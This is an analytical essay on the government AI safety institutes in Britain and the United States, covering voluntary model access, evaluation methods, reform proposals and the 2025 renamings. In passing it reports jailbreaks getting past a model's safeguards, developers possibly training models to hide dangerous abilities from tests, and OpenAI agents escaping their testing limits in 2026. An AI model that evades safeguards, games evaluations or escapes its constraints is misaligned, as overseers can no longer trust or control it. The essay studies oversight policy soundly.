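# Critiques of the government AI safety institutes, 2024 to 2025

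## What the AI safety institutes were set up to do

AI safety institutes are government bodies whose technical staff study and test advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The UK launched the first in November 2023, the US announced its own the same week, and Japan followed in February 2024. The institutes mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. People disagree about where the frontier begins, as the UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper ministers presented to Parliament.

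The first two institutes have both changed their names. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its name again in 2026.

### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute grew out of a programme with both industrial and safety aims. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large systems that are trained on huge volumes of data and can do many kinds of task. In the launch press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said they wanted "sovereign" British capability in this technology and wide use of it across the economy. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement. The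 plan included safety from the start, largely so that businesses and the public would trust the models enough to adopt them.

By September the emphasis had shifted, and ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, called it "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, by his count, the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. The advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and security officials such as the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

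Sunak (2023) announced the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October and launched it a week later, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff. The department kept the rest of the Taskforce's remit, which was to find uses for AI in the public sector and to strengthen national capability. The institute therefore took on the safety research but not the job of promoting AI, although its founding paper still presented wider adoption as one benefit of safer systems.

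The U.S. Department of Commerce announced its own institute in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), during the same summit and in the week that President Biden issued his executive order on AI. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency more than a century old. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing and security, and work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content.

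*The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) gives a narrower account of the US AISI's origin. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, recalls that the White House had already persuaded leading companies to let the government test new models before release, and somebody had to design and run those tests. Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped write the executive order at the White House, became the institute's first director in February 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

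Japan opened its institute the same month. Other governments then set up their own bodies or gave the role to existing ones. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of these bodies, which first met in San Francisco that November.

### The first-wave model

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because they share a design. All three are part of government but have no regulatory powers. The UK AISI belongs directly to the science department, the US AISI to NIST, and the Japanese institute to an information-technology agency under the economy ministry. They are built around technical experts and focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than the full range of government work on AI.

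Araujo and colleagues found three functions in the institutes' design. Research is technical, mostly empirical work on what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards work turns the results into guidance that developers can follow. Cooperation covers the institutes' dealings with companies, academics and each other, including their part in an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chaired. Evaluations, the tests the institutes run on models, connect all three functions. Researchers devise the tests, standards writers make them repeatable, and governments that use the same tests can compare results.

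Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, in which experts work out good practice and write it down, from setting one, in which an organisation makes the guideline firmer and often enforceable. The first-wave institutes mostly develop standards. In July 2024, for example, the US AISI published draft guidance on how developers should prevent deliberate misuse of their models. Kelly discussed it that month in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She agreed with the interviewer, Gregory Allen, who suggested that the guidance could have an effect without being binding, because a bank's chief technology officer might read it and then ask Google or Microsoft whether they follow it.

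The three "first wave" institutes shared a design but differed in how closely they followed it and how much they had done. By October 2024 only the UK AISI had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US AISI had the most detailed plans. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and expected to draw on its partners' evaluations. The US was ahead of Britain on standards, since NIST already had a widely used framework for managing AI risk, while Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

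The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, does much of what an AI safety institute does: it has a safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models, and represents the EU in the international network. But it is also a regulator. Variengien and Martinet (2024) pointed out in *AI Safety Institutes* that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets the Office request information from companies that provide models and impose sanctions. They added that the Office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack.

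Even the softer European instruments are backed by law. The Act's obligations phase in over three years, and in the meantime companies can sign up to codes of practice. A company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act, while one that declines has to prove its compliance in another, more burdensome way. A company that ignores guidance from the US AISI faces no such consequence. Araujo and colleagues nonetheless thought that most countries would do better to keep their institutes out of regulatory work, though they granted that an agency with both experts and regulatory powers might write technically sounder rules.

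### What the institutes do to a model

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A test of a finished product in use also takes into account the surrounding software and the people who rely on it. The UK government planned early evaluations in four areas: abilities that could help someone do harm, such as skill in biology or hacking; effects on society, including bias and manipulation; the strength of a model's safeguards; and tendencies that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

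In November 2024, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the director and chief technology officer of the UK AISI, described its methods in *Our First Year*. The institute had evaluated 16 models by then. The quickest method is an automated benchmark, which tests a model's abilities with hundreds of questions. In red teaming, which is slower, specialists in a particular threat act as attackers and work through scenarios with the model to see what a determined abuser could get from it. The third method, the human uplift study, resembles a randomised trial. Researchers recruit people who stand in for likely users, such as complete novices or computer science undergraduates, and measure whether help from an AI model makes them better at a potentially harmful task. This is closer to what a government needs to know, because a model can answer exam questions about chemistry without making anyone more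 dangerous.

The institutes' evaluations do not certify that a model is safe. The British evaluations have no pass mark, and the institute takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Ilott and Leung wrote that their tests were not "government safety certificates". Reich recalled that colleagues in Washington were careful to make the same point, because they examined a narrow range of dangers and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

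Much of the work depends on pre-deployment access, which means that a company lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it. A warning is most useful at that stage because the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, described the British approach to MPs a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing. He said the government should at a minimum be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. Testers therefore need the chatbot if people will use the model through one, or the whole model if the company will publish it for anyone to download and alter.

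For the leading commercial systems, the AI Safety Institute did not ask for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that its behaviour depends on. Testers could send prompts and read replies through the same kind of channel as a customer, known as API access. Their one privilege was that the companies agreed not to log their prompts or use them in later versions of the model, so that a question about weapons, for example, would not become training material. By February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

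### The case for a body without powers

The founders were responding to a lack of government testing. Sunak complained in October 2023 that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely in-house. Clifford thought this was responsible, but OpenAI had no serious rival at the time. With competitors in the market, every further month of testing would be a month without customers, and companies would be more tempted to cut testing short. Clifford also worried that private companies could not test properly for the worst biological or cyber threats because they do not know what intelligence services know about them.

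Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who gave evidence alongside Clifford, added that the science of evaluation was young. Mian argued that public money does the most good at that stage because everyone has so much to learn.

These are reasons for the state to employ people who can test models, but they don't explain why those people should have no powers. The founders justified that separately, with an argument about timing. Sunak said that the UK would not "rush to regulate", partly from a general presumption in favour of innovation and partly because legislators could hardly write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. On this view, the institute would first supply that understanding, and laws could follow. At the launch, Sunak said that binding requirements would probably be necessary but that for now it was better to move quickly without them, according to Bracknell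 News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

Kelly reasoned similarly in Washington, and added that existing American regulators already had authority over many uses of AI, such as a bank's use of it to decide on loans. Kelly told CSIS that the US AISI was "not a regulatory organization" because the underlying models were new and changed so fast that the body studying them had to be nimble. Araujo and colleagues argued that an agency that makes binding decisions is slowed down by the procedures it needs to keep them fair and open, and that a small group of specialists that makes no such decisions can do without most of those procedures.

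The remaining part of the case was that companies would cooperate. Kelly said they were "eager to work with us" because an accident would hurt their business as much as anyone's. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave this some early support, with warm statements from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from senior figures at Microsoft and Meta. But such praise was easy to give, and Clifford told MPs that the testing agreement the companies had reached with a group of governments at Bletchley was "not a law".

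Reich offered a better reason to expect cooperation, which was that it benefited the companies. A company whose model had been through government tests could credibly say that it did not grade its own work, and would be in a stronger position if someone later tried to hold it liable for a disaster. Reich therefore inferred that the original promises could not have been hard for the White House to negotiate, but had not been present at the negotiations. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the institutes' insistence that they certify nothing, because the tests protect a company's reputation only to the extent that outsiders treat them as some kind of reassurance.

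Araujo and colleagues suspected that companies had a second motive for granting access. They wrote that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate it, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. If that is right, companies cooperated partly because of powers that the institutes lacked but their governments might one day use. Cooperation would then depend on how likely regulation looked, as well as on how well the institutes and the companies got along.

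### The lines of criticism

Objections began before the institutes opened. On the day of Sunak's October speech, Brent Mittelstadt, an academic at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised the reluctance to regulate (Oxford Sparks, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). Civil society researchers criticised the dependence on company goodwill, notably in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, and some politicians later agreed. In a House of Lords exchange of June 2026, a peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Other critics dispute the choice of risks. Some want more attention to bias and fairness, while industry-minded groups, especially in the US, fear that a focus on safety will hold back innovation. Critics also worry about the institutes' closeness to the companies,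 overlap with existing standards bodies, funding and legal standing. Concerns about funding and legal standing are strongest in the US, where Congress had neither authorised the institute nor given it dedicated funding by the time Reich left.

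## Voluntary access to models and the limits of testing

A company preparing to launch a frontier model decides whether to show it to an institute, how long before the launch, and in what form. The institute tests the model and tells the company what it found. The company then decides whether to launch the model, change it first, or hold it back.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, criticised this arrangement in *Safety first?*, an essay published in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society, as well as specialists in how other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, establish that a product is safe. They also reviewed the research literature, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, and published the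 full study that July as *Under the radar?* (2024). They concluded that evaluations have some value for exploring what a model can do, but cannot establish that the model, or a product built on it, is safe in real conditions. The interviews are good evidence of what evaluators distrust about their own tools, but weaker evidence of how often tests have misled anyone, which the essay does not count.

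### Whether the company hands the model over

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised before the Bletchley summit to let the UK AISI test their latest models ahead of release. In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not done so. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed in its newsletter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before deployment, and that only London-based Google DeepMind had given access. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, at the time the most powerful publicly available model.

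*Safety first?* repeated the figure of three developers out of four as evidence that the voluntary agreements were weakening. But Meta is not among the four companies that the essay lists as having made the promise, so perhaps only two promises were broken. The UK AISI had also reported in February that pre-deployment testing was under way, which fits the press account only if the models came from Google DeepMind or a company that the reports did not cover. The institute's first published results do not settle the matter, because they came from tests it ran in April 2024 on models that were already public, as it explained in *Our fourth progress report*. It may have tested unreleased models without publishing the results.

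According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that the reports, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission. They asked the government which models it had tested before release, what it had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result. Their press release, carried by Wired-Gov, called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report its reasons. It reflected badly on the arrangement that a parliamentary committee had to ask such basic questions. Without a public record, a company could refuse access with little damage to its reputation.

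In August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding between the US AISI and both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risk. The memoranda set terms for cooperation but gave the institute no power to compel it.

### What a tester can learn through an API

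With only API access, a safety institute's staff cannot see the data the company used to train the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered this a serious handicap. Testers who don't know what went into a model will struggle to judge which dangerous abilities it might have, or whether the developer could have prevented them earlier.

Voluntary access also makes cheating harder to detect. A developer can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, so that a high score measures memory more than ability, or it can choose the tests on which the model does well. When the test is for a dangerous ability, the developer may instead want a low score, and could train the model to refuse the questions it expects while leaving the ability in place. Choosing favourable tests works mainly for a company's own evaluations, since an institute picks its own tests. To guard against the other tricks,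 the UK AISI keeps some details of its methods confidential, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. This is a reasonable defence, but outside researchers can hardly check a test whose details they cannot see.

Two joint reports that the British and American institutes published in late 2024 best show what voluntary testing could yield. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institutes had tested before its release for biological and cyber abilities, skill in software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and in most cases obtained answers that the safeguards should have stopped. The second report, in December, covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 publicly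 available hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Both reports warned that the institutes had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have widened the findings.

Anthropic gave testers access voluntarily, and they found a real weakness. But the company had released the upgraded Claude on 22 October, four weeks before the public could read how easily testers had got past its safeguards. In the meantime, Anthropic was free to decide how to respond to the finding.

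Publication can also depend on the company. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of what an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### From the tested model to the product in use

The model that an institute tests may differ from the one that people use. Small changes to a product built on a foundation model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the tests have little bearing on what billions of people eventually get. This can happen without bad faith, because developers keep adjusting their models before and after launch. Clifford's minimum, a test of the model in its public form, would cover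 the launch version but not later updates.

More fundamentally, the essay argued that a model's safety depends on how and where it is used. Engineers who test an aircraft engine know roughly how and where an airline will run it, but nobody knows this about a general-purpose model. An institute might establish that a model gives a novice no useful help with a weapon and still not know whether a chatbot built on it gives benefit claimants the wrong advice.

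This argument is right about everyday uses, but it applies less to the dangers the institutes concentrated on. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, that matters in almost any product that contains it, so it is sensible to test the model on its own. The evaluations are therefore more informative about a few severe kinds of misuse than about AI safety in the Ada Lovelace Institute's broad sense of the term.

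### The comparison with drug approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making the UK AISI part of a larger regulatory system. AISI would work with sector regulators to test products where people use them, perhaps starting with tools the government itself was piloting, and would examine the people and decisions behind a system as well as the model. Parliament would give AISI and those regulators the power to demand models, training data and documentation. Britain could make this access a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people. Parliament would also let them block a release or take an unsafe product off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry might have to cover some of this.

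The essay's case for these powers relied heavily on a comparison with medicines. A drug company must meet the regulator's standards for quality and evidence, and the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The essay argued that the voluntary regime for AI was like testing drugs to standards set by the manufacturer alone, with nobody able to refuse approval. It concluded that testing is meaningful only when backed by a statutory power of approval.

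Half of that comparison is unfair to the institutes, which devise their own tests. The half about refusing approval is accurate, but the essay itself raises a difficulty with it. A clinical trial tests whether a fixed compound helps people with a particular illness, and regulators and companies can agree beforehand on what counts as success. A general-purpose model has no defined list of intended uses, so approving one for release would be closer to approving a compound for whatever anyone wants to take it for. The analogy works much better for a finished product with a defined job, such as a chatbot that advises patients, but sector regulators would have a better claim than the institutes to decide whether to approve it.

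The remedy is also in some tension with the diagnosis. If evaluations cannot establish whether a model is safe, a regulator that relies on them will sometimes block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's answer was that giving the regulator powers first would lead to better methods, because a regulator that can refuse approval has the leverage to set standards in the public interest. That is plausible, and a law could put the burden of proof on the company. But it is a forecast about how the science would develop under regulation, and interviews about the state of the science in 2024 provide little support for it.

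### A tester that is not a regulator

Four months later the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued for keeping the two jobs separate. The think tank, founded by the former prime minister, had gathered people from industry, universities and civil society to respond to a bill the new Labour government was drafting. Press reports suggested that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the UK AISI into an arm's-length body.

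The paper accepted much of the criticism. It agreed that safety is not an isolated property of a model, and it called for binding duties on well-resourced developers to manage and report risks, and for a statute to make the UK AISI independent of ministers. But it opposed turning the institute into a regulator, arguing that the institute would lose its standing as a trusted technical body and its productive relationship with industry. It proposed the National Data Guardian as a model, a statutory office that gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce. A new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary, but the participants disagreed about how soon.

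This shows that there are options besides relying on goodwill and creating an institute that can ban models, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of trust. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted the UK AISI to share relevant findings with regulators, partly so that regulators could hold developers to account for breaking their commitments. If the tester can pass findings to an enforcer, a company has much the same reason to be guarded as it would if one body did both jobs, unless the law also requires it to hand over the model. Such a requirement would make the tester less dependent on the company's goodwill.

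The two-body idea still has support. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026)). The UK AISI has shown no wish to be a regulator. In October 2026, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop good practice with the companies (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)).

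### Access in 2026

Events in the first part of 2026 supported the case for cooperation. In a Commons debate in May, which Westminster Brief published, the government's spokesman praised the UK AISI for engaging with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. Engagement does not necessarily mean testing, but this was a much better position than the press had reported two years earlier. The same month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the agreements with two companies in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

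Access then failed for a reason that had played little part in the 2024 dispute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said "they're American companies" and called the request standing policy, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to a set of American organisations. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to models the two firms had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

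The administration had been moving in this direction for months. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described it as dictating which companies could use new models from the same two developers. The administration dropped the request about Britain by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days.

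A British statute that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there. The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested a broader rule that would make access a condition of operating in the country at all. That rule would have covered Anthropic and forced it to choose between a British legal duty and a request from its own government. Some companies might have left Britain or delayed their products. But the episode hardly shows that relying on goodwill works, since Britain lost access without having passed any law that anyone might have objected to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the UK AISI should rely less on privileged access and do more to build up British testing firms and tools.

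The American arrangements also remained voluntary. President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the testing framework under that order was final but would not describe its contents, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Without the text, outsiders could not tell how long the government would have to test a model or what would happen if a model did badly. MPs had made a similar complaint in 2024, when they wanted a list of tested models and refusals.

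The most thorough parliamentary verdict in Britain was *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November. The MPs, drawn from three parties, called the UK AISI's work invaluable and said voluntary cooperation had made it possible. They also found that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. They listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, of any requirement to prove safety before release, and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. They treated irreversible releases separately, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The remedies they proposed went beyond the institute to a statutory duty on developers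 to prevent harm, targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

The committee's list of gaps includes the lack of controls on what companies do with a model before they release it, which the 2024 debate about release powers mostly missed. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits placed on them during testing. The chair of the science committee raised the incident with the minister for AI in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The AI Security Institute wrote the following month that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Even a regulator with full power to block a launch could not control a model that its maker was already running in-house, unless the regulator's power of access began well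 before the launch.

Ministers have so far declined to legislate. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told Byrne and other MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, and might even work inside the laboratories. He presented this as a principle for countries to discuss during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, went further and proposed making independent evaluation before release an established requirement, like safety assessment for aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that a British rule might leave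 Britain without technology it needs for its defence. His objection is more serious than the claim that regulation spoils relations with industry, because it would apply even to a well-designed law enforced by a separate body. But it concerns Britain's bargaining position, and has little bearing on what the United States could require of companies under its own jurisdiction.

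## Which risks the institutes cover, and the 2025 renamings

An institute with access to a model still has to decide which risks to test for. By late 2024, critics were objecting to that choice for conflicting reasons. Some thought the mandate was too narrow, others thought it burdened innovation, and some questioned whether the institutes were necessary at all.

### Too narrow, too cautious or redundant

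The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the safety institutes to cover a broader range of risks. Its researchers thought that red teaming and benchmarks, among other weaknesses, dealt poorly with bias and fairness, according to a survey of the safety institutes by Araujo and colleagues.

In Britain, these critics mostly objected to how the institute spent its time, since its stated mandate already included much of what they wanted. Its 2023 evaluation plans covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination and privacy harms, and the UK government suggested that the institute might also build tools for finding bias in training data. Sunak promised that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* later reported.

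Araujo and colleagues replied that a specialised body can do one job well. AI will affect almost every sector, and the agencies that already oversee those sectors are better placed to handle most of the consequences. Frontier models change so quickly that it makes sense for one team to work only on keeping up with them. Araujo and colleagues also advised the institutes to publish their priorities and the reasons for them, so that outsiders could see what they were leaving for later. This is a good defence as long as somebody else does the work the institutes leave out.

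The complaint about innovation came mainly from American interest groups, who feared that guardrails would slow companies down in the competition with China. There is little evidence that an institute has had this effect. On China, Araujo and colleagues cite an October 2023 commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which was published before the American institute existed. Their European example concerns the AI Act, which is a law rather than an institute. An institute that cannot delay a release takes up little of a company's resources beyond the staff time the company chooses to spend on the tests. The critics have a better case against the institutes' voluntary guidance, because companies could find it hard to ignore if their customers pressed them to follow it, which Kelly thought possible in 2024.

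Araujo and colleagues raised the problem of duplication without attributing it to any critic. International standards organisations, such as ISO and the UN's telecommunications agency, were already preparing to cover AI. China wanted international cooperation to run mainly through the UN, which would also give a voice to developing countries that have no institute. The institutes also risked duplicating each other's work, because most were doing general evaluations that would produce similar results in any country.

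One answer was for each country to specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the supply of computer chips, could study how to govern computing power, while Britain and Canada could use their researchers to advance the science. Araujo and colleagues saw a difficulty in how information about models would flow between an institute that only does research and one housed within a regulator. They also argued that traditional international bodies are often slow, and that some redundancy is useful as an extra safeguard. The case for redundancy is convincing for testing, where a second team may find a weakness the first one missed, but less so for standards, because a company that faces two sets of guidance has to work out which to follow.

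### Britain's turn to security

Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, renamed the UK institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an AI summit in Paris. Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2025).

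In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle's department said the UK institute would now focus on serious AI risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nonetheless insisted in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

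The press release did not mention the danger of AI escaping human control, and Fortune asked Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, why the institute no longer focused on it. But Kyle still listed it among the institute's subjects in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute clearly did drop research on bias and discrimination, while freedom of speech had not been among the evaluation priorities of 2023 to begin with.

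Kyle's first reason for leaving bias out was historical. *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament, said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025). This was wrong about the institute's early months. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published an experiment in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. The researchers had chosen career advice because it could affect a person's later earnings.

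In Munich, Kyle argued that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians", and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". His argument has some merit, since people disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair. But the careers experiment mostly measured how far the recommendations diverged, and anyone who thought the gap harmless could still use the numbers. Deciding that fraud is a serious enough risk to study also takes a value judgement, although a less contested one.

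Kyle's best reason was that other people would do the work. He told Onwurah that the department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. As he described them, neither involves testing new frontier models for bias. Universities can run an experiment like the careers one on a public model, but few outsiders get to examine a model before its release.

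Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made much the same point to The Independent. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and could not tell whether the government still planned to deal with such harms elsewhere. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting these harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

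Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, doubted that the change would even deliver security. The British institute was about to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory, while AI companies were selling their models for military use. Khlaaf warned that frontier models have security flaws and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. Superficial tests "under the banner of security" could pass such systems before they were ready. On this view, a security institute should examine the armed forces' own AI as closely as it examines how criminals might use chatbots.

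The renaming also disappointed Bhatti, who wrote *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI. Bhatti said that the new name "achieves little" because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks, and wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. The institute's job would then have included promoting AI, which ministers had kept out of its remit in 2023.

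The supporters quoted in the press release were Hogarth and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start. Amodei promised to keep working with the institute but mostly discussed how Anthropic's Claude might help public services, the subject of an agreement the government announced the same day. He did not comment on the decision to drop bias.

### Washington's "demonstrable risks"

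Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute could neither censor nor regulate anyone. He also promised that commercial systems would stay secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, found the language "somewhat contradictory".

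Under the more precise instructions that followed, the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would assess AI systems from the United States and its adversaries, track how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and look for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider in or trigger malicious behaviour. It would also represent the United States abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

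CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation was its sharpest break with the first-wave institutes, which used their international role to agree on tests and share results. CAISI would be testing American companies' models while arguing against rules that other governments might apply to those companies.

"Demonstrable" is a strange word for the dangers on Lutnick's list. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, objected that the word makes other risks sound hypothetical, when some of those harms are already on record. She added in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that a risk will remain speculative if nobody studies it. The British careers experiment supports her. Two prompts that differ only in the parents' occupations are enough to demonstrate a bias, whereas researchers can only estimate how much a model would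 help someone make a chemical weapon. It makes sense to give priority to weapons because so many people could die, but that reason concerns how severe the risk is, not how demonstrable.

The department did not mention bias, or the work on authenticating AI-generated content that it had announced in 2023. It did not name loss of control either, though the words "such as" did not exclude it.

The change nevertheless got a fairly warm reception. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, saw it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the attention to security flaws and to domestic and foreign models, and thought Congress now needed to provide enough resources and authority. CIO Dive reported that two trade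 groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also responded favourably. The council liked the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

These groups had some reason for relief. Trump had revoked the Biden order on AI within days of taking office, and could have closed the institute too. Carson's reading fits the list of dangers better than Lutnick's talk of censorship, because the institute was already testing models for biological and cyber risks in 2024. It fits the duty to oppose foreign regulation much less well, and Carson's statement left that duty out.

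The control over access to new models that Constantin described in 2026 went far beyond any restriction the old institute could have imposed on innovators.

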